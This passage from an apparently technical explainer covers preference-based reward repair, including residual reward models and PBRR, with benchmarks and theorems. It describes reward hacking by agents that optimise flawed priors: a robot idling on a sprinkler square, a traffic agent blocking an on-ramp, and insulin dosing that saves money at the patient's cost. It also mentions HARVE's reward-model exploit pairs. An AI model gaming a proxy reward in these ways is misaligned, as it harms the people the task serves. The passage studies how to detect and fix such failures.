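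The correction also worked with a reversed prior on the door-unlocking task, but the agent learned more slowly than PEBBLE did with no prior. Recovery takes time even when the final result is just as good, because while the reversed prior dominates, the agent practises the wrong behaviour and people answer questions about clips of it.

With a prior of zero, the model is PEBBLE without the initial exploration, and it did slightly worse than PEBBLE. Comparing the model with PEBBLE therefore slightly understates the value of a good prior, because the model lacks that exploration.

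When the prior is random, the correction must both cancel the noise and supply a useful reward. If the noise lies between −0.5 and 0.5, cancelling it can use up half of the correction's range. Unlike a reversed prior, a random prior gives the network no information about the task.

### Why a clean reversal is an easy case

The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can repair a reversed prior by learning a single number. If it sets g to −k × r₀, the learned reward becomes

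r₀ − k × r₀ = (1 − k) × r₀

If the correction is −k times the prior reward, any k above 1 fixes the sign of a reversed reward. The network doesn't have to learn about buttons or robot arms, because the hand-written reward already contains that knowledge with the wrong sign. The evidence is also about as strong as it can be, since an error-free program's answers disagree with a fully reversed reward in almost every comparison, and those answers all push k in the same direction.

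Most errors in a prior reward don't have this structure. If the reward omits a penalty for harsh braking, its value is the same for smooth and harsh rides, and the network has to learn the effect of braking from its other inputs. If the prior overvalues one manoeuvre, most comparisons will still be consistent with it, so they won't train the network to correct the error.

The dangerous shortcut from an earlier section shows both difficulties. The shortcut's true reward is −10, but the prior gives it 4 points and the ordinary ride 1. Only 5% of the comparisons involve the shortcut. If each ride is one step, the correction can lower the shortcut only to just above 3 and raise the ordinary ride only to just below 2, so the shortcut still scores higher however many passengers reject it. On benchmarks built around this kind of error, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that residual reward models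 did poorly even after many preferences.

The model also has no explicit test for conflict, and the prior's coefficient is fixed at 1. If the prior is reversed, the network learns a correction that outweighs it, without flagging the problem. An engineer could check for this afterwards by plotting the correction against the prior's value and fitting a line. A slope near 0 means the learner has largely kept the prior, a slope near −1 means it has cancelled it, and a slope below −1 means it has reversed it. For an error like the shortcut, though, the slope would stay near 0, and the engineer would have to look for the few situations where the correction has reached its limit.

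## Choosing comparisons that expose a wrong prior

A learner can correct only the errors that show up in people's comparisons, and the prior reward influences which errors show up. In many methods, the agent first trains on the prior reward, and people then compare clips of its behaviour. If the prior steers the agent away from a better behaviour, people never see that behaviour and can't say they prefer it.

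In the running example, passengers compared rides that differed by a full unit of speed. Suppose instead that they compare recordings of the shuttle's own trips. The shuttle is maximising a reward for speed, so every trip is about as fast as possible, and two trips typically differ by only 0.1 units. The information in a comparison grows roughly with the square of that difference, so each answer gives the learner about 1/79 as much information about θ. After 50 answers, the estimate is still +0.98 instead of +0.24, and Box's check doesn't reveal the conflict, because z is only about −0.7. The learner would need almost 4,000 answers to learn as much as it did from the original 50.

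The dangerous shortcut is even harder to catch this way, because a shuttle that maximises its prior reward takes the shortcut on every trip. People then compare one shortcut with another, and no answer can show that an ordinary ride is better.

### Why asking about uncertain pairs may not help

Many preference-learning methods collect labels for the pairs on which their model is least certain. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They describe this as a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, however, choosing uncertain pairs led to higher returns than other selection methods, even though the simulated teacher rated more of those pairs as ties.

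A fixed prior reward makes this approach less reliable. In an ensemble of residual models, every member adds its own correction to the same prior, so the members can disagree only about the correction. If the prior rates two clips equally, a disagreement of 0.1 changes the predicted preference by about 2.5 percentage points. If the prior rates one clip higher by 3, the same disagreement changes it by less than half a point, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. The learner therefore tends to skip pairs where the prior strongly favors one clip, even if it favors the wrong one.

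Uncertainty sampling also can't choose a clip that nobody has recorded. A small tomato-watering task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) shows how much this matters. In that set of puzzles, the agent receives one reward while a hidden performance function measures what the designer wanted. In the tomato task, a robot earns reward for watering tomatoes but can also make dry tomatoes look watered, a trick that *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes as using a bucket. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a version with a sprinkler square. The prior reward function rewards the robot for standing on that square, while the true one rewards only the first visit to each of nine tomatoes.

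Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried Cao and colleagues' residual reward model on this task, and it got stuck:

1. The first agent, trained on the prior, heads for the sprinkler.
2. Three tomatoes lie on the way. People prefer the runs that water more of them.
3. The correction raises the reward for the squares around those three tomatoes.
4. The next agent has even more reason to go that way, so it never reaches the tomatoes in the top half of the grid.

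People's answers were accurate, but they only ever concerned one part of the grid.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the same model did so well on robot-arm tasks because the priors in those tasks already led the robot to make real progress. That can't explain the model's success with a reversed prior. A more likely reason in that case is that the clips still differed in how close the arm came to the button.

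Two details of the set-up may also have contributed to the failure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, while Cao and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards an agent for varying its behaviour. The residual model still limited the correction at each step to 1, which may be too small to cancel the sprinkler's reward.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

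Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), brings in outside behaviour. It requires a reference policy, which is an existing and possibly mediocre way of doing the task. Each round has five steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward, which is the prior plus a correction g. In the first round, g is zero.
2. Record a number of runs by this agent and the same number by the reference policy.
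3. Ask people to compare every agent run with every reference run.
4. Split all the comparisons so far into agreements, where the original prior ranked the two runs as the person did, and contradictions, where it didn't.
5. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons, and start again.

Training finds whatever behaviour the current reward rates most highly. If that rating is too high, comparing the behaviour with the reference policy is likely to show it. In the gridworld, people compare a robot standing on a sprinkler with one that waters a few tomatoes.

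To fit the correction, PBRR minimises the sum of three terms:

cross-entropy loss

\+ λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over the agreements

\+ λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over the contradictions

The cross-entropy loss makes the corrected reward fit people's answers. The λ₁ term keeps the correction near zero on runs that the prior ranked correctly, so that the learner doesn't damage the parts of the prior that work.

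The λ₂ term determines which rewards the learner changes to correct a mistake. Suppose passengers prefer an ordinary ride, with a prior reward of 1, to the shortcut, with a prior reward of 4. The learner can raise the ordinary ride's reward, lower the shortcut's, or do some of each, all with the same cross-entropy loss. But raising the ordinary ride's reward may also raise the rewards of other mediocre rides that resemble it. The λ₂ term penalises changes to the preferred ride's reward, so the learner lowers the shortcut's reward instead.

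This is the right choice if the prior is over-optimistic, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect most priors to be. If the prior gives a good route too little reward, the learner has to raise the reward of a preferred run, and the λ₂ term hinders this. The two penalties therefore shrink as data come in. Both λ₁ and λ₂ equal 10 divided by the number of agreements, so the loss gradually approaches plain cross-entropy.

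Under this schedule, the penalty weight after 361 comparisons is about 0.03 for a prior that agrees with people 90% of the time and about 0.28 for one that agrees 10% of the time. The assumption about the prior therefore lasts longest when the prior agrees with people least, whereas the adaptive methods from clinical trials discount a prior faster when the data contradict it.

### A count of contradictions

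The split in step 4 also gives a running count of how often people have contradicted the original prior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this count only to decide which penalty applies, but it could also serve as a conflict test. For the shuttle, the designer's prior predicts about 14 contradictions in the original 50 comparisons, but passengers typically produce 37.

When PBRR chooses the pairs, a high count of contradictions doesn't mean that most of the prior is wrong, because PBRR selects pairs to expose the prior's mistakes. In the gridworld, one bad run can also produce 19 contradictions, because each round's 361 comparisons come from only 19 runs of each policy.

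Mistaken labels also affect the split. If people answer 10% of questions wrongly at random, about a tenth of the pairs that the prior ranked correctly end up among the contradictions, where the λ₂ term protects the worse run. Comparing each run with 19 others limits the effect of random errors, since the chance that most of a given run's answers are wrong is about 4 in a million. It doesn't help against a systematic error, such as inverted labels, which would affect all 19 answers.

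### Four priors that fail under optimisation

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists the terms of each reward.

| Task | Prior reward | True reward | What an agent does under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus at the sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | Stays on the sprinkler |
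| Merging traffic | Mean speed, acceleration, distance between cars | Commute time instead of mean speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic keeps moving |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Infections, lower restrictions, smooth changes | The same, plus political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Expected cost of treatment | Health risk from blood sugar | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |

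The errors look small when the rewards are written out. The traffic prior gets two of its three terms right. The pandemic prior leaves out one term, though that term has a weight of 10, the same as infections.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much such errors harm performance when an agent maximises the prior. The last column of the next table rescales their results so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1.

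| Task | Reference policy | Agent trained on the prior | Agent trained on the true reward | Prior's score on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | −1.3 |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | −41 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −1.8 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | −18 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomatoes and used different reference policies except in the pandemic task, so these figures give only a rough idea of the size of the problem. Their main graphs use the same kind of scale but cut off everything below −1, so a poor policy that scores below −1 looks the same as a disastrous one.

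Each of the four priors correlates with the true reward until an agent optimises that prior. None is reversed, so the benchmark tests a different kind of error from the shuttle designer's mistake about speed.

The reference policies were deliberately modest. The lockdown policy imitated strategies that governments had used. The insulin policy imitated a handful of demonstrations by a standard automatic controller, and the traffic policy imitated a handful by a model of human driving. The tomato policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes.

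A program, rather than a person, chose between runs, using the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives under the true reward. It compared whole runs instead of short clips (except for insulin, where runs last 5,760 steps), because people's judgements of short clips don't match summed reward well. But a judgement on a whole run doesn't show which step was bad.

### How well the repair worked

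Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives:

- Maximising the prior with a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and no preferences.
- Learning a reward from scratch, using the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most.
- Learning a reward from scratch by comparing the agent with the reference policy, with the same kind of penalty on departures.
- Cao and colleagues' residual reward model.
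- The residual reward model with comparisons against the reference policy and a penalty on departures.

They tuned the departure penalties using the true reward, which gave three of the alternatives an advantage that PBRR didn't have.

After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative on three tasks. On the traffic task, it matched learning from scratch using uncertain pairs. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative and outperformed its reference policy on all four tasks. The main results are averages over three random seeds.

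PBRR was also more stable than the other methods on every task except insulin. The others often got worse after receiving more preferences, so an engineer without access to the true reward would struggle to know when to stop them. In the gridworld, a reward learned from scratch still had a serious fault after 1,800 preferences. The trajectory with more visits to tomato squares had always won the comparison, so the learner rewarded the robot for being on a tomato square, and the robot stayed on one.

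Each round takes between 361 comparisons, for the tomato and traffic tasks, and 6,241, for the pandemic task. Two pandemic rounds use about 12,500 answers, roughly 30 times as many as Cao and colleagues' volunteers gave. People might be able to sort the runs instead of answering each question separately. A pandemic round has only 158 runs, and sorting them from best to worst would take roughly 1,000 comparisons if the answers were consistent.

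PBRR was less stable and did worse on all four tasks when plain cross-entropy replaced the three-term loss, because the correction started to reward the reference policy's own poor actions. Removing one penalty at a time hurt performance only on the pandemic task, where the λ₁ term mattered more, and on the insulin task, where the λ₂ term mattered more. Residual models trained with the three-term loss were still less data-efficient than PBRR, except on the traffic task.

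In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced half of PBRR's comparisons with pairs in which both runs came from the current agent. PBRR then did worse in the early rounds on the tomato and pandemic tasks, and its performance fell in later rounds on the insulin task. On the pandemic task, the modified version eventually did better than the standard one, so comparisons between an agent's own runs may be useful once the worst errors are gone.

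PBRR still came close to the best possible result when its prior broke the assumption of optimism by penalising the robot for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. It also beat the other repair methods, but needed more preferences than it did with an optimistic prior.

The repaired rewards were usually good enough to train new agents from scratch, but on the insulin task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. An agent that optimises harder can find errors in the reward that earlier agents did not expose.

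### What the theorem covers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a version of PBRR has cumulative regret of order √T after T rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks toward zero. They assume that a run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model.

This version keeps a list of the policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far. Before asking for a comparison, it finds the two policies on the list that differ most in ways the learner is uncertain about. If the agent and the reference policy are both on the list and differ by more than 1/C₁ of that pair's difference, people compare the agent with the reference policy. Otherwise, they compare the pair that differs most.

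In the four benchmark tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set C₁ to 0, which skips the check, because finding these policies is impractical with a neural reward model. The theorem doesn't cover this case. Its bound on regret is proportional to C₁, so it would be zero at C₁ = 0, which can't be right for an agent that begins by maximising a bad prior.

When the version with the check ran for 50,000 rounds in three small random environments, its regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half. Even in environments this small, the experiment required making the learner far more confident than the theorem allows, because with the theorem's margin of uncertainty the learner would not have ruled out any policy in a practical amount of time.

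A second theorem does apply when C₁ is 0. It guarantees that, with unlimited data, the final agent does at least as well as the reference policy. An agent that is optimal under the learned reward has no regret under that reward, so none of its runs ranks below a reference run. If the learned reward orders these pairs as people do, none ranks below a reference run under the true reward either. The proof requires error-free answers based on regret, but the benchmark's answers were noisy and based on total reward.

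The strength of this guarantee depends on how good the reference policy is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried a randomly initialised reference policy, which guarantees only that the agent will end up no worse than random.

PBRR can also stop improving once it beats the reference policy. Suppose the shuttle has four routes:

| Route | Prior reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut across the square | 4 | −10 |
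| Ring road | 3 | 2 |
| Riverside road | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary route (reference) | 1 | 1 |

Passengers reject the shortcut, the learner lowers its reward, and the shuttle switches to the ring road. Passengers mostly prefer the ring road to the ordinary route, as the prior predicted, so the learner has little left to correct. The riverside road is better than the ring road, but nobody ever compares the two. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which PBRR is very efficient. In the second, an agent chooses among 100 options and the prior overrates only one. A single comparison with the reference can be enough, while picking pairs at random takes about 50 comparisons on average to include the faulty option.

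### Asking where the prior is confident

A learner without a reference policy can look for pairs on which the prior makes a strong prediction. In the shuttle example, the prior's confidence depends on the difference in speed. The next table shows the average number of answers needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the point prior θ = 1, using a running likelihood ratio that compares the prior with a coin flip.

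| Difference in speed | Prior's prediction for the faster ride | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | About 800 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 33 |
| 1 | 73% | 9 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 3 | 95% | 2 |

A learner that prefers pairs close to 50–50 would choose the top row, the slowest way to discover that the prior is reversed.

If passengers compare the shortcut with an ordinary ride twice and reject it both times, the odds against the prior reach 111 to 1. But if only 5% of the pairs involve the shortcut, the prior's success on the other 95% outweighs its failures, and the total evidence against it shrinks. Like any choice based on earlier answers, targeting suspicious pairs doesn't create extra false alarms.

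If the prior is right, most of these questions will get the expected answer and teach the learner little. The learner could make them a fixed share of the questions it asks, much as ARRoW-CB reserves a share of its actions for random choices.

### Asking where rival rewards disagree

We can also choose questions whose answers would change what the agent does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot collecting food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has limited time, which leaves only two sensible routes. Both collect a cherry and miss a pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

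The algorithm samples several reward functions from its current posterior and finds a good policy for each. It picks the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question that is expected to reveal the most about that difference. In simulations, including a driving task, it matched or outperformed earlier methods while asking far fewer questions.

An overconfident prior would defeat this approach. Under the shuttle designer's N(1, 0.25²), only about 1 draw in 32,000 has a negative θ, so practically every candidate policy drives fast and the algorithm has no basis for selecting comparisons about speed. With the mixture prior from the earlier section, which gives N(0, 2²) a weight of 0.2, about a tenth of the draws are negative. Ten draws then have a 65% chance of including at least one slow-driving policy. The vague component therefore affects which comparisons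 the learner selects as well as how it interprets the answers.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) chooses the prompt and pair of responses about which the learner is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty with a confidence region around the reward's weights, so it can still select a pair when the model's prediction is confident. *UBP2* (2026) combines uncertainty with how strongly the model expects people to prefer a run, and searches all the agent's stored experience instead of a small batch. Favouring behaviour that the model rates highly should help with over-optimistic priors, but the search is limited to behaviour the agent has already tried.

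Other methods start from what the designer probably overlooked. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) work out which features a person's earlier teaching covered poorly, then aim comparisons at those features. Each question comes with an explanation of what to pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, the targeting did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further. For the shuttle, the method could reveal a missing penalty for harsh braking if none of the earlier examples involved harsh braking. It is less suited to finding errors in features that the designer covered thoroughly.

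For language models, developers can test a reward model on comparisons designed to expose its faults before training any agent. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, built 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 kinds of exploit. Each pair matches a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness of reward models. All eight reward models they tested failed badly on some subcategories. Such a test can find only the faults that someone thought to include.

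Targeted comparisons are a poor basis for a single overall weight on the prior. In the shortcut example, random pairs gave a calibration slope near 1. If the shortcut appeared in half the pairs, the slope would fall to 0, and the learner would discard the whole prior because of one bad manoeuvre. To avoid this, it can use the targeted answers to fit a correction and set the overall weight from a separate random sample.
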